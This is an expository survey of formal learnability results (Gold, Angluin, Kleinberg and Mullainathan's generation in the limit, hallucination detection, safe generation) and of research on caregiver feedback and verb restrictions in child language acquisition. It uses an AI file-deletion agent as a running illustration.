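Each grammar on Horning's list also specifies how often each sentence should occur. In 1988 Angluin examined what happens when the learner lacks this information. In her setting, which Kalavasis and colleagues also use, the examples are drawn independently from a distribution that gives positive probability to every string in the target and none to any other string. Angluin showed that if the learner must succeed with probability 1 whatever that distribution is, it can identify only the classes it could identify from every text, so Gold's limits apply again.

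An adversary who can no longer delay a string can make it rare instead. In the earlier example of languages made of a's, Ln contains the strings of one to n a's and L∞ contains all strings of one or more a's. The adversary starts with a distribution that produces only "a" and finds a number of draws after which the learner will almost certainly guess L1. The adversary then makes "aa" so improbable that it will almost certainly not appear within that many draws. On this distribution the learner must eventually guess L2, so the adversary finds how long that takes and makes "aaa" rarer still. Repeating this forever gives a fixed distribution over L∞ on which the learner guesses L1, then L2, then L3, and with high probability never settles.

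Random sampling therefore makes absence informative only if the learner also knows something about how rare a permitted string can be. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, describe a learner that succeeds if it can compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. With such a bound, the learner knows how long to wait before treating an absence as evidence, and the adversary can't make the next string rarer than the bound. A variation of their method works if the strings become steadily less probable along a known list.

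### Learners that prefer short descriptions

Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, drop the assumption that sentences are independent and replace the list of grammars with the set of all computer programs. They assume that a computable process, supplied with random coin flips, produces everything the learner hears, so a sentence can depend on earlier ones at any distance. They also assume that speakers never make grammatical mistakes.

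Their learner predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of all programs that could have produced the input so far. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs count for much more than long ones. A program that allows anything is short, but it does not compress the input because it captures none of the patterns. In effect, the learner looks for the shortest total description of the data, which includes both the rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained.

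Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the language with the right probabilities. The learner gives that program weight 2⁻ᴷ among those it combines, so it assigns any stretch of input at least 2⁻ᴷ times the true probability. If the learner used its predictions to encode what it heard, it would need on average at most K more bits than someone who knew the true probabilities, however long it listened.

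Overgeneralization uses up this fixed allowance. If the learner gives probability Δ to words that cannot grammatically come next, it leaves only 1 − Δ for the words that can, and so wastes at least log₂(1/(1 − Δ)) bits on average, which is at least 1.44Δ. The total waste cannot exceed K bits, so the expected values of Δ, added up over an infinite input, cannot exceed K × ln 2, or about 0.69K. The theorem as printed gives a looser bound of K/ln 2, about 1.44K, but the proof gives the tighter one. Either way, the total is finite, so the average error per word falls towards zero.

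Chater and Vitányi apply this to a restriction that linguists have often thought unlearnable without negative evidence. English allows "John is too stubborn to expect anyone to talk to" but not "John is too stubborn to visit anyone who talked to". If a learner's probability for the ungrammatical continuation never shrank, its errors would add up to infinity as such contexts recurred, which the theorem rules out. The learner also doesn't become too cautious, since it never gives a possible continuation zero probability and its serious underestimates also have a finite expected total.

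This does not contradict Gold's result, because the standard of success is different. The learner only has to predict well what people actually say, and it can stay wrong forever about sentences that nobody says. Each error is weighted by how often the situation comes up. That seems reasonable for conversation, but a rule about deleting files may matter most in a situation that comes up once in ten years, and an error there would add almost nothing to the total error.

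The bound is also a weak guide to how fast a child could learn. Nobody knows K for English. If it were a million bits, the expected total number of errors would be at most about 693,000, or less than 0.7% of 100 million words. But the bound would not limit errors over the first 500,000 words, because it would allow more than one per word.

A child or a machine also could not run the learner exactly. To weight the programs correctly, it would have to know which of them would eventually produce the input and which would run forever without doing so, and no algorithm can determine this in every case. Programs can, however, approximate the ideal predictions. Chater and Vitányi show that enough positive examples contain the necessary information, but they leave open whether the limits of real learners would only reduce their accuracy or would prevent them from extracting much about language at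 all.

### Which absences should a learner notice?

Critics of indirect negative evidence doubt that a learner could know which absences matter. *indirect negative evidence* (2016), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, presents Pinker's version of this objection, which is that infinitely many grammatical sentences also go unheard, so the learner needs some way to tell which absences are evidence that a sentence is ungrammatical.

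English allows "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat". Suppose a child would expect to hear the exact phrase "the asleep cat" 0.1 times in the available speech if it were grammatical. The chance of never hearing it would be about 90%, so its absence would mean little. If the child instead counted "asleep" before any noun, and expected to hear that five times, the chance of never hearing it would be about 0.7%. The speech is the same in both cases, but the strength of the evidence depends on which phrases the child groups together, and speech doesn't come already grouped.

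Yang makes the other version of the objection, which concerns frequency. Words and combinations of words follow Zipf's law, so a few are very common and most are rare. Yang argues that this makes it very hard to tell an improbable form from an impossible one. The difficulty depends on how rare the form is. Over the 4,280,000 sentences that Morgan estimated a child needs, the chance of missing a form is about 1.4% if it occurs once in a million sentences and about 65% if it occurs once in ten million.

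In *Another Look at Indirect Negative Evidence*, Clark and Lappin (2009) reply that a learner can use a string's absence from the input to answer a membership query, which asks whether the string belongs to the language. Parents don't answer such queries, but Clark and Lappin show that a learner can simulate a limited number of them, given lower bounds on how probable grammatical strings are. Their analysis also allows some ungrammatical strings in the input.

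This partly answers Pinker, because a learner that asks about particular strings doesn't have to consider every unheard sentence. Checking more strings also requires relatively few extra sentences. In the simplest case, where the input contains no errors and any grammatical string occurs on average at least once per 1,000 sentences, about 4,600 sentences are enough to check one string with a 1% risk of wrongly rejecting it. About 11,500 are enough to check 1,000 strings with a 1% risk of wrongly rejecting any of them. But a string ten times as rare requires ten times as many sentences. Yang's objection therefore still applies to forms that are too rare for any useful lower bound, and Clark and Lappin say that the bounds need independent justification.

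Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, offer a reply based on simplicity. They review the results on ideal learners and argue that the same approach can be "scaled down" to particular constructions. The learner compares whole grammars by how briefly each describes the input, so it does not need a separate list of absences to watch for. A restriction makes the grammar longer, but it shortens the description of what people say because the grammar no longer reserves probability for the forbidden form.

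Suppose that stating a restriction on one verb takes 50 bits. If the unrestricted grammar assigns equal probability to two patterns for that verb, and speakers only ever use one, the restriction saves one bit per use and offsets those 50 bits after 50 uses. If the unrestricted grammar assigns the missing pattern a probability of only 1%, the restriction saves about 0.0145 bits per use and takes about 3,450 uses to offset them. The absence of a pattern is evidence for a restriction to the extent that the learner's current grammar predicted that the pattern would occur. Experiments on preemption and entrenchment test which uses of a verb speakers treat as this kind of evidence.

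This seems to be the better answer to Pinker, since it derives the expected frequencies from the grammars under comparison. But the learner still needs a notation for grammars, and the notation affects which restrictions have short descriptions. Chater and Vitányi estimate that changing from one fairly simple grammatical formalism to another alters description lengths by hundreds or perhaps thousands of bits. These differences stop mattering with unlimited data, but at a saving of 0.0145 bits per use, overcoming a disadvantage of 1,000 bits would take about 69,000 uses of the verb. For many verbs, the learner's initial notation could therefore determine whether it finds the restriction at all.

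## Producing valid examples without knowing the boundary

A speaker who never learns whether English allows "donate them a book" can still say "donate a book to them." Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) asks what becomes possible if a learner only has to produce valid strings. Under their criterion, called generation in the limit, the learner must eventually reach a point after which every string it produces belongs to the target language and has not yet appeared among the examples. Unlike Gold's learner, it never has to name the language.

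As in Gold's model, the learner sees a text for one language from a known list of candidates, and nobody tells it whether its outputs are valid. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any particular candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is the target. Every candidate must be infinite, or the learner could run out of new strings.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm can produce valid examples without knowing the language's boundary, for every countable list of languages, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. All the languages that grammars or computer programs can describe fit on such a list, so the result covers many classes that no learner can identify from text. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) gives the example of a Python-writing model that needs to keep producing valid programs but doesn't need to recover the language's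 whole grammar.

### Strings that are safe under every candidate

Suppose the target is either the set of all strings or the set of strings of even length. An adversary can hide which one it is for as long as it likes, but a learner that produces only even-length strings is right in both cases. In the office example, the user's three deletions leave 17 other .tmp files in the folder. Rules A, B and C all permit deleting these files, so the agent can delete them without working out which rule the user meant.

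If the list of candidates is finite, this method always works after a fixed number of different examples. Some groups of candidates may have only finitely many strings in common. Let m be the largest number of strings that any such group shares. After m + 1 different examples, the candidates that contain all of them share more than m strings, so they must share infinitely many, and the learner can keep producing new ones forever.

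An infinite list of candidate languages may leave no safe strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a class in which each language is an endless sequence of evenly spaced numbers plus any finite set of extra numbers. However many examples the learner has seen, they might all be extras, so no other number belongs to every remaining candidate. The learner therefore has to produce strings that could be wrong, but must eventually produce only correct ones.

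### How the algorithm works

The algorithm uses what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical languages. A candidate is critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. After t examples, the learner looks at the first t candidates, finds the last critical one, and produces the first string in it that has not appeared.

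Suppose the list begins with these five sets of numbers:

1. all positive whole numbers
2. multiples of 3
3. even numbers
4. multiples of 4
5. even numbers above 4

The target is the even numbers, and the examples begin 12, 6, 8, 10, 14.

| New example | Candidates considered | Last critical candidate | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | all positive whole numbers | 1 | No |
| 6 | 1 to 2 | multiples of 3 | 3 | No |
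| 8 | 1 to 3 | even numbers | 2 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 to 4 | even numbers | 2 | Yes |
| 14 | 1 to 5 | even numbers above 4 | 16 | Yes |

The 8 rules out the multiples of 3. After the last example, the learner switches to a language narrower than the target, so its guess is wrong but the number it produces is still valid. With only these five candidates, the learner could have produced multiples of 12, which belong to all of them. The algorithm is needed for infinite lists of candidate languages that have no strings in common.

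To see why it always works, suppose the target is candidate number z. Each earlier candidate either contains the whole target or lacks some string of the target, and a candidate that lacks one is ruled out when that string appears. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so eventually every earlier candidate that remains contains it, and the target becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical candidate further down the list must then lie inside the target. From then on, once the learner is considering at least z candidates, the last critical one is either the target or a subset of it, and everything the learner produces from it is valid.

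To identify the target, the learner would also have to pick it out of this nested sequence, which positive examples may never allow. It doesn't need to know z to generate valid examples. Its only remaining mistake can be to guess a language narrower than the target, and its outputs are still valid because everything in the narrower language is also in the target.

No program can decide in general whether one infinite language is contained in another. The full algorithm therefore compares candidate languages only on a finite initial list of strings, which it extends until it finds a new string to produce.

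The list does have to be countable. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang, 2025) gives two uncountable classes of languages as a counterexample. Every language in the first class contains all whole numbers from some point upwards, every language in the second contains all negative numbers, and languages in either class can contain any other numbers as well. A learner can generate from the first class by counting upwards and from the second by counting downwards, but no learner can generate from the two classes combined.

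### Validity and breadth

A program that only produces the sentence "I am a language model" makes no false statements, as Kalavasis and colleagues point out, but it isn't much use. They asked whether a generator could be valid and also have breadth, meaning it can produce every target string it has not already seen. Machine-learning researchers call a lack of breadth mode collapse.

They proved that if a class is not identifiable from text, no generator can achieve both, provided a program can check which strings the generator is able to produce. This condition holds for any generator that writes one symbol or word-piece at a time, as current language models do. The argument is simplest when the examples come in arbitrary order. If a generator eventually had exactly the right range, the learner could compare that range with each candidate on longer and longer stretches of strings and name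 the first candidate that matched. The learner would then have identified the target, which is impossible for these classes.

The theorem also holds when the examples are independent random draws from the target. Validity alone is much easier in that setting, since the probability that the generator is invalid can fall exponentially with the number of examples. Allowing the generator to miss finitely many strings doesn't help if it must eventually stop changing. If the learner also gets negative examples, it can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable class.

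Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, measure breadth differently. They list the target's strings in a fixed order and measure what share of the first n strings the generator ever produces, as n grows. On some targets the 2024 algorithm's share falls to zero. A later algorithm of theirs guarantees at least half for every countable class. No algorithm can guarantee more, because an adversary reveals one string for every string the learner produces and so can reach about half of them first. This is compatible with the impossibility result, because a generator can cover half the target over time without its range matching the target at any moment.

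A generator can produce a high share of its target overall and still leave large gaps. If it produces every whole number except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for each k, its share approaches 100%, yet the gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei show that for some countable classes, every generator that eventually becomes valid must leave arbitrarily large regions of the target almost empty. For an office agent, such a region might be a whole type of permitted task that it hardly ever performs, which a user may mind more than a small loss spread evenly across all tasks.

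### Recognising invalid outputs

If a generator can learn to produce only valid strings, one might expect that another program can learn to check it. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied a detector that sees positive examples of the target and can check, for any string, whether a language model could produce it. The detector must determine whether all the model's possible outputs lie in the target, and must eventually settle on the right answer. The researchers interpret the target as the set of true statements and any output outside it as a hallucination, which is fluent but false.

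They proved that such a detector exists for a countable class exactly when the class is identifiable from text. In one direction, a learner that has identified the target can act as a detector by checking the model's possible outputs against the target one by one. In the other, a learner can identify the target by running the detector on each candidate language as if that language were a model's set of outputs. The positive examples rule out candidates that omit part of the target, and the detector rules out candidates that contain anything outside it. The learner then names the first candidate that passes both tests.

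The theorem concerns a whole set of outputs, which is usually infinite. A detector can handle any single string by calling it invalid until it appears among the examples. The detector is then always right about an invalid string and eventually right about a valid one. This default-deny rule rejects every valid string the detector hasn't yet seen.

With labelled negatives, detection becomes possible for every countable class. The detector treats the model as valid until it finds a negatively labelled string that the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training language models on human feedback, but the theorem assumes that every string eventually receives a correct label. They leave open how many negative examples a reliable detector would need, and whether it could work if some labels were wrong.

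### When the negative evidence is incomplete

Developers often have some examples of harmful behaviour but no complete set of labels. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models this with a target language and a harmful language that may overlap. The learner sees every string of each language, labelled with the language it comes from, and must eventually produce only new strings that are in the target language but not the harmful one. If only finitely many such strings exist, or none, it must eventually refuse every time.

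Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that a learner able to do this for all classes could be used to identify any class from positive examples, so no such learner exists. Their proof uses refusals to compare candidates. If the learner refuses to generate from one language while treating another as harmful, the first presumably lies inside the second. Someone could then order the candidates from narrow to broad and avoid the over-broad guesses that prevent identification.

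Suppose, in a version of the office example, that a project has infinitely many numbered folders, each with infinitely many files. The user permits deleting anything except protected files, which are either all the files in the first n folders, for some n, or all the files in the project. If the agent sees protected files only from folder 1, it must eventually propose deletions elsewhere. When it does, an adversary reveals a protected file in folder 2, waits until the agent proposes a deletion beyond that folder, and moves on to folder 3. If this continues forever, every file is protected, but the agent keeps proposing deletions. If the agent stops proposing deletions beyond the folders revealed so far, the adversary reveals no further folders, and the agent fails because the files in later folders are safe to delete.

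The agent in this example has plenty of negative evidence, but it must learn the protected set only from examples of protected files, so it faces Gold's problem again. It never receives confirmation that a file is unprotected, and a file it has seen under the general permission may later turn out to be protected. Under the theorem, no learner can be reliably both safe and useful for all classes, though particular classes can still be manageable.

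Negative evidence can also be ambiguous. A user might complain that one of two deletions was wrong without saying which. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees only pairs of items, one in the target and one outside it, without being told which is which. Every member of the target must appear in some pair. If no language in a countable class is empty or contains every item, the class is identifiable from correct pairs exactly when two conditions hold. Each language must have a tell-tale set. Any two languages, neither of which contains the other, must also share at least one item and together cover all items.

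Hiding the labels can make an easy problem impossible. If the target is one of two disjoint infinite languages, a single positive example identifies it, but an adversary can form pairs with one item from each language, and these pairs fit both. Pairs work better than positive examples alone for the class of languages that each contain every string except one. If a text for this class may include a single wrong example, an adversary can list every string, and the list fits every language in the class. But every correct pair contains the missing string, so a learner that counts how many pairs lack each string can find it despite any finite number of wrong pairs.

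Bai and colleagues show that, for some classes, a learner can generate from perfect examples but not if the adversary adds one false example or leaves out one true one. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, because the classes may be uncountable. They also consider a learner that can ask whether particular strings belong to the target. If it can generate from a class with finitely many questions, it can also do so with none. With unlimited questions, it can identify every countable class. An agent that asks its user ten questions may still avoid many mistakes, but the result for finitely many questions doesn't measure that benefit because it concerns only what eventually happens.

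### From generators to agents

These results mean that an agent may be able to stay within its permissions even when it cannot learn to recognise every kind of violation. It can keep to actions allowed by the narrower candidate rules it has not ruled out, without ever locating the boundary. Judging whether another agent's whole range of behaviour is permitted is harder, and may be impossible from examples of permitted actions alone.

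But a generator chooses what to produce, while a user usually asks an agent for something specific. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, where the learner must complete someone else's string. They assume that every candidate language contains arbitrarily long completions of each prompt, but a request to an agent may have no permitted completion. If the user asks it to free up disk space and every large file is protected, the agent should refuse, and the theorem does not show that it can recognise this.

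The learner also gets no signal when its outputs have become reliable. In the worked example it produced two invalid numbers before any valid ones, and on another list it could produce a million. It would still succeed in the limit, but an agent that deletes a million protected files before becoming reliable is unacceptable. Anastasopoulos and colleagues cite work by Arenas and others showing that even for simple classes, the number of examples needed can exceed any bound that a program could compute. Nor can the learner calculate how many examples it needs from the exponential rate that Kalavasis and colleagues proved for random examples, because the rate's constants depend on the unknown distribution. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) adds that most of this research ignores how much computation the learner uses.

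The impossibility results, like Gold's theorem, don't rule out good performance in ordinary use. A detector that fails on some sequence of examples might still catch 99% of the false statements that a particular model makes, and a safe generator might work well on the kinds of harm its developers expect.

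## What recordings show about how parents correct children

Gold suggested that children might receive negative evidence that nobody had noticed, and since 1970 researchers have looked for it in recordings of families. The debate over their findings often fails to separate four questions: whether parents react differently to ungrammatical sentences, whether all children get such reactions, whether children use them, and whether children could learn without them.

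### Approval, repetition and rewording

Brown and Hanlon used transcripts of three children, whom they called Adam, Eve and Sarah. They found replies in which a parent plainly approved or disapproved, such as "That's right" or "No", and checked whether the child's preceding sentence was grammatical. The parents' approval depended on whether the sentence was true, not on whether it was grammatical. Eve's mother approved of "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", while Adam's mother objected to a grammatical sentence that gave the wrong day for a television programme. Brown and Hanlon also found no sign that adults understood well-formed sentences better than badly formed ones.

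Brown and Hanlon's study is good evidence about explicit approval in three families, but people often cite it for the much broader claim that children get no negative evidence at all. *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman, 1984) covers 40 pairs of mothers and children, ten from each of four age groups. It confirms that approval did not depend on grammar, but it also reports how often mothers repeated what the child had said. Mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 21% of ill-formed sentences and 12% of well-formed ones. Mothers of older children showed no such difference.

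Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, studied a wider range of implicit reactions, including clarification questions, in conversations between four mothers and their two-year-olds. Clarification questions tended to follow ill-formed sentences, and exact repetitions tended to follow well-formed ones. This fits the earlier result if mothers usually change something when they repeat an ill-formed sentence. A mother who hears "She falled over" is more likely to answer "She fell over?" than to say "falled" herself.

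A recast, or reformulation, is a reply that keeps the child's meaning but changes the form. In 1988 John Bohannon and Laura Stanowicz reported that over 90% of adults' exact repetitions followed well-formed sentences, while over 70% of their recasts and expansions followed ill-formed ones. These percentages measure how reliably a recast signals an error, not how many errors receive one. Most of a parent's recasts could follow errors even if the parent let most errors pass.

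### How much one reaction is worth

By the early 1990s there was fair evidence that some parents react differently to errors. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, argued that these reactions were of little use to a child. No type of reaction occurred with all children at all ages, and the reactions were so unreliable that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical.

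A similar calculation with the repetition rates for two-year-olds shows why the number is so large. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that a sentence is ungrammatical. If the mother repeats it, that chance rises to about 63%, and if she doesn't, it falls to about 47%. Since she repeats only about one ungrammatical sentence in five, most attempts leave the child slightly more confident that an ungrammatical sentence is correct. The child would have to say the same ungrammatical sentence about 150 times before the evidence, on average, reached odds of 99 to 1 against it.

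Hardly any child says one sentence that often. But a child who leaves out subjects makes the same mistake in "Need some milk" and "Going there", and could combine the reactions to both. *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations* (Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports 322 missing subjects but only 17 wrong plurals in 4,200 utterances by children aged two to five. At those rates, a child would omit 150 subjects in about 2,000 utterances but would take about 37,000 to make as many plural errors. Marcus's number is therefore a much weaker objection for common errors than for rare ones.

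To learn by adding up reactions, the child must also know what the parent was reacting to. If a child says "My want big cookie" and his mother says "What?", she may be reacting to the wrong pronoun or the missing article, or she may not have heard him. This is the credit assignment problem, and it resembles the problem of deciding which absent phrases to count together as indirect negative evidence.

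In 1997 Matthew Saxton published his contrast theory, which responds to both objections. He proposed that when an adult immediately answers a child's error with the correct form, the child notices that the two forms compete for one meaning and adopts the adult's. One exchange might then be enough, since it shows the child both where the error is and how to correct it. Saxton tested this by teaching invented verbs with irregular past tenses to children aged about five. The children learned the past tense forms better when an adult supplied them in response to the child's own error than when they simply heard them.

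As with "went" and "goed", this works only if the child already expects a single form. An adult who answers "I gave her the hat" with "I gave the hat to her" isn't correcting an error. By Bohannon and Stanowicz's figures, up to three in ten recasts and expansions followed error-free sentences, so a child who took every rewording as a correction would give up many good sentences. But where the child rightly expects one form, Marcus's calculation hardly applies, because the child isn't estimating a frequency.

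### Whether children use the replies

Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, followed five children between their second and fourth birthdays, three learning English and two learning French. The parents reformulated erroneous sentences more often than they repeated error-free ones, and did so most with the youngest children. The children sometimes used the corrected words in their next turn, and they objected when the adult had misunderstood them. Chouinard and Clark proposed that parents often reformulate to check what a child means, and that the child infers a correction on noticing that the adult's words differ but the meaning is the same.

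This is strong evidence that the children were paying attention but weaker evidence that they were learning, because a child can copy a phrase without changing the rule that produced the error. The evidence over longer periods is mixed. In *A Data-driven Investigation of Corrective Feedback on Subject Omission Errors*, Hiller and Fernández (2016) used computational methods on a comparatively large set of transcripts and found that corrective replies were associated with fewer missing subjects later. Nikolaus and colleagues report that Saxton and two colleagues looked for effects after twelve weeks and found gains for only 3 of 13 types of error.

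In recordings, parents do not often reformulate children's errors on irregular plurals such as "mice", and children rarely use the reformulations to correct themselves immediately. In experiments with 56 and 99 three- and four-year-olds, children did not always learn effectively from their own errors. A longitudinal analysis of two common syntactic errors found that more recasts predicted less grammatical speech later.

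The last result is more likely to arise because parents recast more when a child is struggling, much as people see a doctor more when they are ill, than because recasts do harm. Favourable results could also have other causes. Children make fewer errors as they grow older whatever their parents do, and parents who reformulate a lot may also talk to their children more. A correlation between parents' replies and children's later grammar can't separate these causes.

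### Coding conversations by machine

Many of these studies cover only a handful of families. Nikolaus and colleagues attribute at least part of the disagreement to small samples, so they trained language models to judge whether children's sentences are grammatical. First, three people labelled 4,200 utterances from CHILDES, a public archive of transcribed conversations with children, marking 32% as ungrammatical, 15% as ambiguous and 53% as grammatical. The annotators read what came before each utterance, because a phrase like "On the table" is grammatical as an answer to "Where do you wanna put your coat?" They did not read what came after, because a caregiver's request for clarification might have biased them, for example by making the child's sentence seem grammatical in retrospect.

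The best model matched the human labels almost as well as the annotators matched one another, so Nikolaus and colleagues used it to label 276,200 utterances from 321 children. In testing, it recognised 72% of ungrammatical sentences. At the error rates they report, about one in six of the sentences it labels ungrammatical would be mislabelled. The labels also follow standard American or British English, so "She don't like it" counts as an error even in families whose dialect allows it.

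The firmest evidence so far on whether a signal exists comes from automatic coding. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2023), a large-scale study, found that caregivers more often acknowledged grammatical sentences, with words such as "okay", and more often asked for clarification after ungrammatical ones. This contradicts Brown and Hanlon's finding that adults understood ungrammatical sentences just as well as grammatical ones, though their better-known finding about approval still stands.

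An average over hundreds of children can hide families where corrective feedback is missing. *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning* (Bala, Heim and colleagues, 2026) examined how caregivers help children learn to ask and answer questions, using conversations that experts had coded for four kinds of feedback, including reformulation. The frequency and complexity of the feedback also changed as the children developed, so a two-year-old and a four-year-old may have quite different evidence about the same mistake.

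Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi also found that children's sentences became more grammatical directly after a request for clarification. In *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, Fourtassi (2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". "Hm?" contains no correction, so the child must already have known how to include the subject. The request may help the child give up the incomplete version, but this exchange alone can't show that, since a child who sometimes includes subjects might have done so on a second attempt anyway.

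### Turning the recordings into an experiment

To test whether a type of feedback causes learning, researchers would have to vary it over several years while keeping everything else a child hears the same, which would be neither practical nor ethical. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning*, ran the comparison on small language models instead. They first trained the models on up to 10 million words of caregivers' speech. Each model then produced sentences, a separate program estimated how caregivers would react, and further training made the model more likely to produce sentences predicted to get the desired reaction.

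The table gives the change in the probability that a sentence was grammatical, in percentage points, compared with models that had received no feedback.

| Reaction that the training rewarded | Models trained on 1 million words | Models trained on 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses the sentence's structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Caregiver does not ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
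| Caregiver acknowledges the sentence | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Caregiver replies with warmth or approval | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Caregiver's reply is close in meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The small loss from warmth and approval fits what Brown and Hanlon observed in 1970. Reformulations may explain the larger loss from replies close in meaning. A caregiver who answers "He want cake" with "He wants cake" stays very close to the child's meaning, so a model trained to elicit such replies may learn to make the error.

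The greatest gain came from caregivers reusing a structure, as when a child says "I eat" and the mother answers "Mommy eats too". Marcus had dismissed a similar pattern as a possible artefact because adults nearly always speak grammatically, so any sentence they repeat exactly is almost bound to be grammatical. Liu and colleagues also think that caregivers reuse good structures because they are competent speakers, without intending to teach. But a reaction can be informative whatever its cause, so their result counts against Marcus on this point.

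The experiment does not answer his objection about noise. The program that supplied the rewards had learned from conversations across the whole archive and estimated the typical reaction to each sentence. A child gets one actual reaction from one parent, who may be distracted. The experiment therefore shows that the recordings together contain useful information about grammar, but not that any one child could extract it from the replies they hear at home.

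It is also unclear whether the models learned what is ungrammatical. None of the caregiver reactions reliably improved their scores on tests that compare nearly identical sentences, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". Nikolaus and Fourtassi's earlier *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* found the same split using only clarification requests. Training that rewarded grammatical sentences directly did raise the scores, so the models could improve. The models trained on caregiver reactions may have learned to keep to safe patterns such as "he is a turtle", just as a generator can produce valid strings without finding the boundary of the language. Liu and colleagues point out that the tests largely miss the errors children make most, such as leaving words out, so the models may also have learned something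 the tests don't measure.

It is still unclear whether children need any of these reactions. Marcus concluded that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning errors, which is hard to dispute for rare errors that few parents remark on. These mechanisms might rely on indirect negative evidence rather than inborn knowledge of grammar.

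## Experiments on how speakers learn which verb uses to avoid

English speakers can say "I gave a painting to the museum" or "I gave the museum a painting". They can say "I donated a painting to the museum", but not "I donated the museum a painting". Causative sentences have the same kind of gap, since English allows "Dad broke the plate" but not "Dad laughed the baby". Children have to extend such patterns to verbs they have heard in only one of the two forms, and also learn which verbs don't allow both. This problem is called Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker.

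In a 1989 book on the problem, Steven Pinker observed that the paradox would disappear if any of three assumptions were false: that children extend patterns to new verbs, that nobody systematically corrects them, and that the exceptions are arbitrary. Most explanations therefore try to show that the exceptions are less arbitrary than they look, or that ordinary speech contains indirect evidence against the errors.

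### The errors children make

*Preemption versus entrenchment* (Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues, 2015) reprints children's errors that Melissa Bowerman published in 1988. A three-year-old said "Don't giggle me", and a six-year-old said "Do you want to see us disappear our heads?" Children also make the reverse mistake and leave out the person who causes an event, as in "Do you think it'll fix?", said at eight years and three months. Another error, "Shall I whisper you something?", said at seven years and eight months, extends the dative pattern to "whisper".

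These examples show that some children go beyond what they have heard, but not how often. Ambridge (2012), in *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, notes that a later study with unusually frequent recordings found no causative errors of Bowerman's type. Many children may therefore never make most of these errors. But they still have to distinguish verbs that can take a new pattern from verbs that can't.

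Parental correction can't fully explain how speakers learn which verb uses to avoid. Ambridge notes that adults reject "The funny clown chuckled Lisa", although few of them can ever have been corrected for saying such a thing.

### Four explanations

Four accounts of how speakers learn the restrictions make different predictions about an error such as "Dad giggled the baby".

| Account | What counts against the error | What should strengthen the restriction |
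|---|---|---|
| Semantic verb classes | "Giggle" has the wrong kind of meaning for the pattern | A clearer grasp of what the verb and the pattern mean |
| Entrenchment | Any use of "giggle" | Hearing "giggle" more often, in any pattern |
| Preemption | "Dad made the baby giggle" | Hearing "made … giggle" more often |
| Tolerance Principle | Too many verbs do not follow the pattern | Learning more verbs that do not follow it |

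Pinker proposed the semantic account in the same 1989 book, arguing that children sort verbs into narrow classes by meaning. "Giggle", "laugh" and "chuckle" describe half-voluntary expressions of emotion, which come from inside a person, so they don't fit a pattern that describes one thing acting directly on another. "Roll", "bounce" and "slide" describe ways of moving that an outside force can also cause, so they fit both patterns. A child who knows what a new verb means can then work out its restrictions without first hearing how people use it.

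This account has an advantage when the verb is new. Researchers taught adults an invented verb, "tam", that meant to laugh in a particular way, and the adults rejected "The funny clown tammed Lisa". They can't have based this on how often people used "tam" in other patterns, because nobody had used it before. But Boyd and Goldberg (2011) point out in *Learning What NOT to Say* that words with similar meanings can behave differently. English allows "She told him the news" but not "She explained him the news", and "the sleepy boy" but not "the asleep boy". Children must therefore learn some restrictions word by word, or at least learn something about the words besides their meanings.

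According to the entrenchment hypothesis, which Martin Braine and Patricia Brooks applied to verbs in 1995, every use of a verb is evidence against the uses that never occur. Anatol Stefanowitsch showed in 2008 how a learner might calculate the strength of this evidence. In a collection of text containing 136,551 verbs, he found 3,333 uses of "say" and 1,824 sentences with the pattern of "told Sue something nice". If "say" were as likely as any other verb to appear in that pattern, it would have appeared there about 44.5 times (1,824 × 3,333 / 136,551). It never did, so a learner could conclude that "said Sue something nice" is not English.

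Boyd and Goldberg object that this would rule out too much. "Snore" is common, and people hardly ever use it with an object, yet "He's snoring his head off" is acceptable. People can also say that somebody sneezed a house in, meaning the sneeze knocked it down. Hearing "She sneezed" many times doesn't make this use of "sneeze" any worse, and Boyd and Goldberg argue that this is because the two uses express different things.

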